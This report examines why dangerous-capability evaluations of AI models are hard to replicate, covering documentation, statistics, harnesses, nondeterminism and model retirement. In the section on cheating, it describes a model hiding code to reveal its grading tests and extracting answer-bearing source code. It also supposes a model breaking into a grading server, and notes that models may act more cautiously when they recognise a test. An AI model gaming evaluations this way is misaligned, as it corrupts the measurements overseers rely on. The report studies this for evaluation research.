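*CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports on another new standard, an accreditation for companies that test AI systems in business software and processes. It is meant to assure customers that a company has the necessary expertise. That could help a developer choose a tester, but an expert tester can still keep poor records.

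Evaluators haven't agreed on a common template. AISI's notes on a discussion among evaluators list as open questions how flexible report templates should be and which information evaluators should share.

### How much of the list can an outsider fill in?

Reed and colleagues scored three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests. All three researchers then settled disagreements together, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. They report totals out of 23, not 28, which fits STREAM's use of alternative criteria for human and automated grading and for tests with and without a human baseline.

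They scored the three cards together, using the best score any card achieved on each of the 23 criteria. The cards fully satisfied 8 criteria, at least partly satisfied another 8, and met none of the other 7. One of the unmet criteria was a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Individual tests scored lower than this combined score. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The highest counts for any test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card. The cards also omitted different details. For the virology test, the Gemini card gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse.

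An outsider filling in the record for o3's virology test could enter the test's name, the answer format, the score and a human baseline. They would have to leave the confidence interval blank and could only partly fill in the elicitation methods. They could also easily enter the wrong tasks, because SecureBio's final version differs slightly from the early variant that OpenAI used.

Reuel and colleagues looked at far more results but checked for far fewer details. For an ordinary benchmark, they checked only whether the source gave the temperature and the maximum answer length. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric, and the maximum length for 95.6%. For agent tests, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and found that the plan and the limits were always missing.

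Some of these missing details may be in the original papers but not in the leaderboards and databases that Reuel and colleagues used. But their check was so basic that a result could pass it and still be impossible to repeat. It didn't cover hardware or the random seed (a number that determines a program's random choices).

### What the record costs to keep

The transcripts of the invented test are small. Fifty tasks with ten attempts each, at two million tokens an attempt, come to one billion tokens. A token is about four characters of English, so that makes about 4 gigabytes of text. At the earlier price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about a dollar a year. (The earlier estimate of 200 gigabytes assumed a token limit 50 times higher.)

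A log that saved every request in full would take up more space because it would store most of the text repeatedly. If each attempt had 400 steps and the harness sent the model up to 200,000 tokens of earlier conversation at every step, the log would grow to about 150 gigabytes, which would still cost less than $40 a year to store. File format also affects size. AISI warns that Inspect's plain-text logs take up substantially more disk space than its default format and can open slowly above 50 megabytes. Seven attempts from the invented test would exceed 50 megabytes.

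The checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, or 500 times as much as the transcripts. Storing one copy would cost about $480 a year, or $4,800 over ten years, about 0.005% of a $100 million training budget. A developer that kept 20 checkpoints from different stages of testing would pay about $9,600 a year.

The price of storage is a poor argument against a duty to keep test records, even one that includes the weights, but security is a better one. A thief who copies an archived checkpoint has the whole model, possibly in a version without safeguards, so the developer has to guard the archive as carefully as the model it sells. Transcripts of a weapons test also need protection, but they are less useful to a thief than a working model.

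Keeping these records also takes staff time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. They hope their template might even save companies time. That applies to a public report, and a complete file would take longer. NAAIMES does not specify which items an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

Testers could sensibly start with what the software can save automatically, including the code version, settings and logs, because this takes them almost no time. They could then record facts that nobody can reconstruct later, such as why they excluded an attempt. A tester can write down the reason in one sentence on the day, but may not remember it a year later.

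## Why can the same test give a different answer?

Even a team that correctly follows a complete record will usually get a slightly different score from the original testers. Part of the difference comes from how computers round numbers, part from luck, and the rest from decisions about the harness and the scoring, on which two careful teams may disagree. The cause matters because running more attempts reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if the teams count cheating differently.

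### Why temperature zero isn't enough

For each token it writes, a model calculates a probability for every possible choice. The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

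Computers keep a limited number of digits in these calculations and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. So a tester's result can depend on how many other people are using the model at the same time.

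A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give exactly the same answers, but no single user controls what everybody else sends, so the same test can give a different answer. Many programmers had blamed the GPU, thinking that its many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

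These tiny rounding differences change the answer only when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable. But once the model has written a different token, it continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 had "New York City".

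The company then replaced the kernels with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the same kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a way to slow down only the users who need repeatable answers. The server writes everyone's tokens quickly in the ordinary way. For those users, it also checks the tokens against a slower, repeatable calculation and backs up if the two differ.

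None of this helps much if the second team has different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size at temperature zero. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9%, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Calculating with more digits, an earlier remedy, makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them. When Cooper and colleagues tried it on seven sample calculations, none gave identical results on all three of their GPU types. They then wrote their own kernels, which gave identical results across the three types for all seven calculations. These kernels handle the largest part of a model's arithmetic but leave some other steps, such as attention,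 to ordinary software.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a change of date in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. The standard template for one of the models they tested, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date into the system prompt, so tests that ran past midnight used a different prompt from tests that finished earlier. On sweeps spanning two calendar days, this made the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts differ between GPUs. The effect disappeared when they held the date constant. Unless the record contains the full prompt as the model received it, someone investigating a failed replication could easily spend weeks on the GPUs before checking the date.

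### What identical output is good for

An attempt at the invented network test can run to two million tokens, so the model will almost certainly meet some near-ties between possible next tokens, which rounding can decide. One different command early on may then send it to a different machine. But there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour success over failure, so most of its effect should average out over several hundred attempts. A team that only wants to know how capable the model is can treat rounding as another source of random variation.

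Making the output repeatable wouldn't remove luck from the score. If a model at temperature zero fails a task in the same way 1,000 times, the testers learn no more than they would from one attempt. A slightly different prompt might have led to success, so a stable score could still be a poor estimate of what the model can do.

Exact repeatability is more useful for checking that a stored transcript is genuine. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's output, notes that if the model, software and hardware are the same and the kernels are batch-invariant, a verifier can rerun the model once and check for an exact match. An auditor could then detect a transcript that the developer had edited or produced with a weaker checkpoint. But companies use varied software and several types of GPU, so an auditor could rarely do this today without the developer's cooperation.

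*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* asks which parts of the process must be deterministic to satisfy a given governance requirement. Probably none must be to satisfy the replicability clause, which concerned only the procedure. The European code does require consistent results, but reading "consistent" as "identical to the last token" would be strange.

### Luck and the choice of tasks

Testers usually let the model vary its answers, because ten identical attempts would be no better than one. Fixing the seed makes the random choices repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it doesn't remove the rounding differences. If testers don't fix the seed, two runs of the same test will differ by chance, and a short calculation gives the size of the difference.

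Let a test have n tasks with K attempts at each. On task i the model has a probability pᵢ of succeeding. The share of successful attempts on that task then varies from run to run with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The score is the average of these shares over all n tasks. If the attempts are independent, the variances add up, and averaging divides their sum by n². For a fixed set of tasks this gives:

Var(score) = mean[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

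Now suppose the tasks are themselves a random selection from a larger pool of possible tasks. Another selection might be easier or harder, which adds the variance of p between tasks, divided by n:

Var(score) = Var(p)/n + mean[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

More attempts at each task shrink only the second term. If the testers chose an unusually easy set of tasks, the score will still be too high as an estimate for the whole pool, even if they run each task a million times.

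If the model has a 20% chance of success on each of 25 tasks in the invented test and an 80% chance on each of the other 25, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for every task. With one attempt per task, the variance of the score on the same tasks is 0.16/50 = 0.0032, so the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard error √2 times larger, or 8 points, and 95% of differences will fall within 1.96 times that, about 16 points. With ten attempts per task, 95% of differences will fall within about 5 points.

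If each team instead draws its own 50 tasks from a pool with the same mix, the between-task variance of 0.09 comes in as well. The table gives the gap within which 95% of pairs of runs would fall, in percentage points:

| Attempts per task | Both teams use the same 50 tasks | Each team draws its own 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 13 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 12 |

A 10-point gap between two teams' scores is therefore a strong sign of a real difference if both teams ran the same tasks ten times each, but unremarkable if each team wrote its own tasks. The standard error of 2.2 points from the earlier coin-toss calculation is slightly too large for a rerun on the same tasks, where the figure is 1.8 points, and less than half the 4.6 points that applies to a claim about such tasks in general.

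The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a server fault spoils a whole afternoon of runs, or if many tasks are near-copies of each other, the true error is larger than the formula gives. METR, a research non-profit that tests how well models carry out long software tasks, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar ones. To estimate its error, it randomly selects families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the result. It repeats this many times. AISI uses a similar method for its cyber tasks, resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times.

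Experience with METR's tasks fits the formula fairly well. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The added long tasks probably account for most of this drop, because a strong model solves nearly all the short ones, so they contribute little to the estimate of where it starts to fail.

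### Three in ten and six in ten

The shortage of tasks is more serious for AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", because the network counts as a single task. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The Wilson interval, a common way to estimate the error range of a proportion from few attempts, is about 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the later one, so the two ranges overlap by almost 30 points.

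Overlapping ranges don't prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide nine successes at least this unevenly between two sets of ten attempts. Here it is about 0.37, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The earlier estimate of about a quarter came from a different calculation, which fixed the success rate at 45% instead of fixing the total number of successes. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% range for the difference between the checkpoints, from 12 points in favour of the earlier one to 60 points in favour of the later one.

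So the ten attempts can't show that the later checkpoint was better at this network, let alone that it was the same. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60% would require about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to about 4.2 billion tokens for each checkpoint.

The later checkpoint also did better on AISI's second network, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never finished it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for the difference. AISI's interpretation that the model had become more capable is still the more likely one, but the two results supporting it are only suggestive.

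The number of completions is the same whether a failed attempt ends at step 5 or step 31 of 32, but the average number of steps completed reflects the difference. AISI publishes that average in a chart with a shaded band around each line. The band covers the range from the worst run to the best, which tends to widen as testers add runs, whereas an error range gets narrower. Reading the band as an error range would be a mistake, especially since some of the older models on the chart had only five attempts at the full budget. A record of each attempt's outcome at each step would let others calculate a proper error range.

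### Two harnesses for one model

Chance can't explain the largest recent gap between two scores for the same model. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing. Although it isn't a dangerous-capability test, it runs a model in a loop of actions and responses, as the network test does.

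ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisation that runs the benchmark, explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. The two headline scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons, so a fair comparison uses rows with the same setting:

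| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness changed the score by at least 36 points in each of these rows. It also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. Across reasoning settings, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness but hardly changed in the other. A team that recorded the harness but not the reasoning setting would have ruined the comparison in the Standard harness and done little harm in the other, and it couldn't have known this beforehand.

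OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed old history. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its main point. OpenAI's version also set its limit at 175,000 tokens, not characters. OpenAI says the two limits are nearly equal here because the text is mostly grids in which each character is a token. In ordinary English, the token limit would allow about four times as much text, so a record that gave only the number "175,000" could mislead a team trying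 to replicate the test.

People soon compared scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the other is better for finding out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer should usually use the second score to decide whether a model crosses a threshold, because an attacker can switch on the same two settings that any paying customer can. A developer that also runs the old harness to measure progress should keep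 both results and label them clearly.

A single limit can matter as much as the rest of the harness. AISI found that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

### When the model cheats

Two teams can run the same attempts in the same harness and still disagree about what counts as a success. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests used to mark it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

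METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving cheating attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the range becomes extremely wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

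METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. A second team might well agree with it without being able to reproduce any of the three numbers.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which would make replication harder still. A team that paraphrased the instructions could get less cheating, and so a different time horizon under any of the three rules. The team would also need METR's method for detecting cheating, since undetected cheating counts as an honest success.

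The question is especially awkward for a hacking test. If a model in the invented test breaks into the grading server and copies the flag, it hasn't attacked the network the testers built, but it has broken into a computer. A strict rule makes sense for a general test of software skill, but a developer that wants to know whether its model could help an attacker should probably record such an attempt in a separate category and look at what the model did.

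### Recalculating from stored results

A score can also change years later without anybody running the model. METR's time horizon comes from fitting a curve to thousands of passes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's estimated chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In early 2026 METR found a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The software had subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which is a common way to stop a curve from following random noise too closely. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model that succeeds on most of the available tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long.

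METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, which reduced its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later that month, METR (2026) reanalysed the same stored results using many other analysis choices. Most of these choices lowered the estimates for recent models, though generally not beyond the existing error ranges.

Surprisingly, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. When METR's analyst altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

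Leaving out the public tasks had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6, lowering the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few long research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the ones responsible. METR's analyst took the drop as an illustration of how much a handful of tasks can matter, and considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of formula. Task selection often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the first term of the variance formula represents this uncertainty.

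The reanalysis needed only a table of each attempt's outcome, each task's family and the time a person needs for each task, which is tiny compared with the transcripts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the analysis code and raw data are public, so outsiders can try their own formulas too. If METR had kept only its published time horizons, nobody could have corrected them without running every model again, which may no longer be possible for some of the older ones.

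A table of passes and failures was enough to correct the curve, but METR couldn't have calculated three horizons for Sol from it unless somebody had first marked which attempts involved cheating. A future team that wants to apply a stricter or looser definition of cheating will need the transcripts.

### When has a replication succeeded?

A failed replication doesn't show why the results differ, and failures are common where researchers have looked. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, examined 18 studies that used OpenAI's models. They could run only five, and could not fully reproduce the results of any of those. The teams need to agree on what counts as a successful replication before anyone can say whether a dangerous-capability test has failed to replicate.

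Requiring an identical score would be too strict, but calling a replication successful whenever the two scores are "not significantly different" is too lenient. Under that rule, 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 agree, and a team could make almost any result replicate by running very few attempts.

A better method is for the teams to agree beforehand on a margin, the largest difference they would accept as unimportant, and then require evidence that the true difference is smaller. This means the whole error range for the difference has to fit inside the margin. Statisticians call this an equivalence test and usually use a 90% range. If the range includes zero but extends past the margin on either side, the result is inconclusive and the teams need more attempts. The comparison on AISI's network would be inconclusive under any sensible margin.

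The margin should depend on the decision. If the invented model scores 42% and the threshold is 50%, a difference of 8 points would matter but a difference of 2 would not. Suppose again that the tasks have success rates of 20% or 80%, with fewer easy ones this time, so that the average is about 42%. With ten attempts per task in both runs, the 90% range for the difference is about 4.2 points either way. For that whole range to fit within the 8-point margin, the second score would have to come within 3.8 points of the first. A faithful rerun of the same checkpoint would meet this condition about 87% of the time.

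With only one attempt per task, the range would be 13 points either way, so the replication could never succeed, even if the scores matched exactly. If only the second team ran more attempts, even a thousand per task, the error in the developer's original score would still leave a range of more than 9 points. A developer that runs too few attempts therefore limits how precisely anyone can later confirm its score. The second team could still measure the checkpoint accurately and find out whether it is above or below the threshold, which may be more important.

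A team that writes its own tasks needs a different standard. With 50 new tasks and ten attempts at each, the 90% range would be about 10 points, too wide for an 8-point margin. Both teams would need roughly 300 tasks to have the same 87% chance of success as before. So the agreement should state, before the scores are in, whether the second team will use the original tasks or new ones.

It should also fix the choices that don't involve chance, including the checkpoint, the harness, the reasoning setting, the token limit, and the treatment of cheating, refusals and crashed runs. If the teams can't agree on how to treat cheating, they can report the score under each rule, as METR did, and apply the margin to each score separately.

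Scores close to the threshold are still a problem. If the model had scored 49%, the margin would be one point, and the teams would need about 640 attempts at each task to have the same chance of success. A sensible policy would avoid this by adding the extra safeguards whenever the score is within, say, 5 points of the threshold. The developer should choose that distance, like the margin, before seeing the first result.

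## Can the test still be run years later?

Two teams can't compare results if the second team can't run the model, even if they agree on a margin, a harness and a rule about cheating. Developers now withdraw many models between one and two years after release. The software around a test also goes out of date, and tasks become less informative once newer models have learned them.

### How long a model stays available

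Most outside testers reach a closed model by sending requests through its developer's API, and those requests fail once the developer retires the model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but a preview model may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. It announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead and gave no reason in its schedule.

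| Model | Date in its API name | Closed to ordinary API customers | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 |

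The European code makes developers keep a description of their tests for ten years, several times longer than any of these models will have been available. Reed and colleagues scored three system cards, including those for Claude Opus 4 and o3. Anyone who wanted to check those two cards by running the models had less than two years to do it.

A well-funded team might still get access to a retired model, but can't count on this. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude models, set their own retirement dates on some of their platforms. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown.

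The third card was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google is handling differently. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. This is worse for a tester than a failed request, because an old test script will still run but will score the wrong model. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* describes a similar problem with OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names, which it interprets as capability levels whose underlying checkpoint can change. Anthropic's names, by contrast, refer to fixed versions.

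An API provider can also remove settings that a test used. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now returns an error. Earlier versions of the API still accept them for some older models. A team that recorded the temperature may therefore be unable to apply it when rerunning the test.

### Versions that were never on sale

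Sometimes the tested checkpoint was never available to outsiders. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. An outsider who wanted to repeat the earlier run, even soon afterwards, would need Anthropic to supply the early checkpoint.

Many dangerous-capability results come from models running without some of their safeguards. Outsiders usually can't get these versions, and the public versions may refuse the tasks.

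Outsiders can get some specialised models by applying. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two levels of access for "approved defenders" under its Daybreak programme, for security work that the system's owner has explicitly authorised. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI added in November, also requires Daybreak setup. A team that attacks its own simulated network might well qualify, but OpenAI decides whom to approve. These models are also retired over time, and OpenAI gave just under three months' notice that it would shut down a preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber on 1 February 2027.

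Outsiders are also losing a way to elicit a model's capabilities. OpenAI used to let customers train some of its models further on their own examples, but it has closed this service to new customers, and existing ones can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. If a developer's test included further training, an outside team would soon be unable to copy that step through the ordinary service.

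### Promises to keep the weights

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not expressly require a developer to keep the weights of a model it has tested, and neither do the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. A litigation hold might cover the weights, but only once a lawsuit is foreseeable. Otherwise, the developer decides whether to keep them.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He called it more than he had seen from any other AI lab, but added that much remained to be done to give people practical access to old models.

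The promise has several gaps for someone who wants to repeat a test. It doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that Anthropic tested but neither released nor used much, or a version specially trained not to refuse requests, which has different weights from the public model. (If the testers only switched off a separate filter, the public model's weights are enough.) The promise would also lapse if Anthropic closed, and it gives outsiders no right to use the weights.

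Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but paying users can still chat with it and researchers can request API access. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company has made no similar commitment for later models. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, and it acknowledges that retiring a model cuts off researchers who need it for comparative studies.

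OpenAI's retirement schedule contains no promise to keep weights. Fans of GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in February 2026, have been asking for such a promise. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a user's proposal that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights, without the training data or methods. These users mostly miss talking with the model, but published weights would also let testers run it indefinitely.

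Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. That is a good reason not to keep every model on sale, but repeating a test only requires bringing a model back briefly. A model with a trillion parameters, as in the earlier storage estimate, needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each GPU rents for $3 an hour, running the model would cost about $660,000 for a year and about $13,000 for a week. The developer would also have to pay staff to get the old model working, but it could reasonably do this once or twice a year for a serious dispute.

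The security risk of keeping weights is greatest for the most dangerous models. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines an AI so dangerous that Anthropic has to shut it down urgently. If Anthropic kept the weights, somebody could steal them, or the AI or a related system could copy them out. He concludes that the company should then not honour its promise to preserve them. Deleting the weights would destroy the best means of finding out what the model could do, so its test records would matter more than usual.

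### What changes around the model

A harness usually depends on many software packages that other people maintain. If its set-up script downloads the latest version of each, a team in 2030 will get a different harness from the one the developer used in 2026, even if nobody has edited the developer's code. The developer can avoid this by saving a container image, a file that contains the harness and the exact package versions it used.

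A saved image of a simulated network can still stop working as it ages. Its servers may use security certificates that expire in 2028, so a model that could log in during 2026 would be unable to in 2030. The team would have to notice this and set the machines' clocks back. Running a known solution to each task first would help them catch such problems, because if the solution no longer works, the task is broken.

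A test that needs the open web is difficult to repeat faithfully after even a few months, because websites change. The developer can record every page the model opened and serve the recordings later, but a second run will probably open pages that were not recorded.

Some testers also rely on a developer's online services. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including their graders, and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. If a tester's file gave only a prompt's identifier in that store, and not its text, the prompt is probably lost.

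To run an old model again, even its developer needs both the weights and serving software that supports the model's design and formats each conversation as in training. If the company has since moved to other chips and rewritten that software, the old version may need repairs. The rounding differences from these changes should mostly average out, but a formatting mistake could make the model much worse at every task.

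Grading models retire on the same schedules as other models. A test that used GPT-4.1 to mark written answers loses its grader on 14 January 2027. Suppose a replacement passes 5% of the answers that the old grader failed, and fails 3% of those it passed. A model that scored 42% would now score:

0.42 × 0.97 + 0.58 × 0.05 = 43.6%

A model that scored 80% would drop to 78.6%. So the new grader raises one score, lowers the other, and shrinks the gap between the two models by 8%. To measure this, the tester has to run both graders on the same answers before the old one is retired, which takes little effort. An open-weight grader avoids this deadline because anyone can download and keep its weights.

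### When the tasks get old

A task can also lose its value when its solution gets into the training data of later models. Suppose 10 of the 50 tasks in the invented test leak, and a new model solves those ten every time from memory. If its true success rate on unseen tasks is 42%, it will score:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 42% = 53.6%

That is over the 50% threshold, although the model is no better at attacking unfamiliar networks.

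Leaked tasks mainly spoil comparisons with newer models. They don't affect a rerun on the old checkpoint, because its weights haven't changed since the original test, unless the test lets the model search the web, where it could now find the solution.

Testers can check for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as machine names, addresses and hidden flags. If a model does much worse on the altered tasks, it was probably relying on memory. Testers can also keep some tasks private, although every company or institute that receives them could leak them.

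A newer model may also have read descriptions of a well-known test and learned to recognise it. It might then refuse, or behave more cautiously than it would in a real network, which would lower its score. This could offset the higher scores that leaks usually cause, so a steady score across several models doesn't show that the test is still sound. Transcripts sometimes show that a model suspected it was being tested, but a model can suspect this without writing it down.

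Finally, a test can become less informative as models improve. In a post for METR (2026), an organiser of a trial of AI help in biology explains that companies used to rule out some risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology question sets. By early 2025, o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone could still run such a test on the next model, but they would learn little from another high score about whether the model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

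### The novice trial

Researchers have to test people to find out whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) switched off. The scorers didn't know which group the work came from.

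The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

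Nobody can now repeat the trial as it was. The AI group gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so even the original participants didn't have the same models throughout. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-5, GPT-4o and other older models*, reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5, GPT-4o and o4-mini, all of which participants could use, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, five days before the date on the trial's paper. By mid-January 2027, nearly all the models in the trial will also be unavailable through their developers' standard APIs. A new team would need the companies' help to run any replacements without classifiers.

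A team could still replicate most of the procedure with new participants and newer models. The paper gives the entry rules, tasks and scoring criteria, and the analysis plan and code are public. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the method repeatable in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and commits to repeating and refining it. The new team would have to follow the amended rules as well as the original registration, because the original pass mark for virus production would make the test harder. The researchers cut that mark to a fifth of its original value after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach it.
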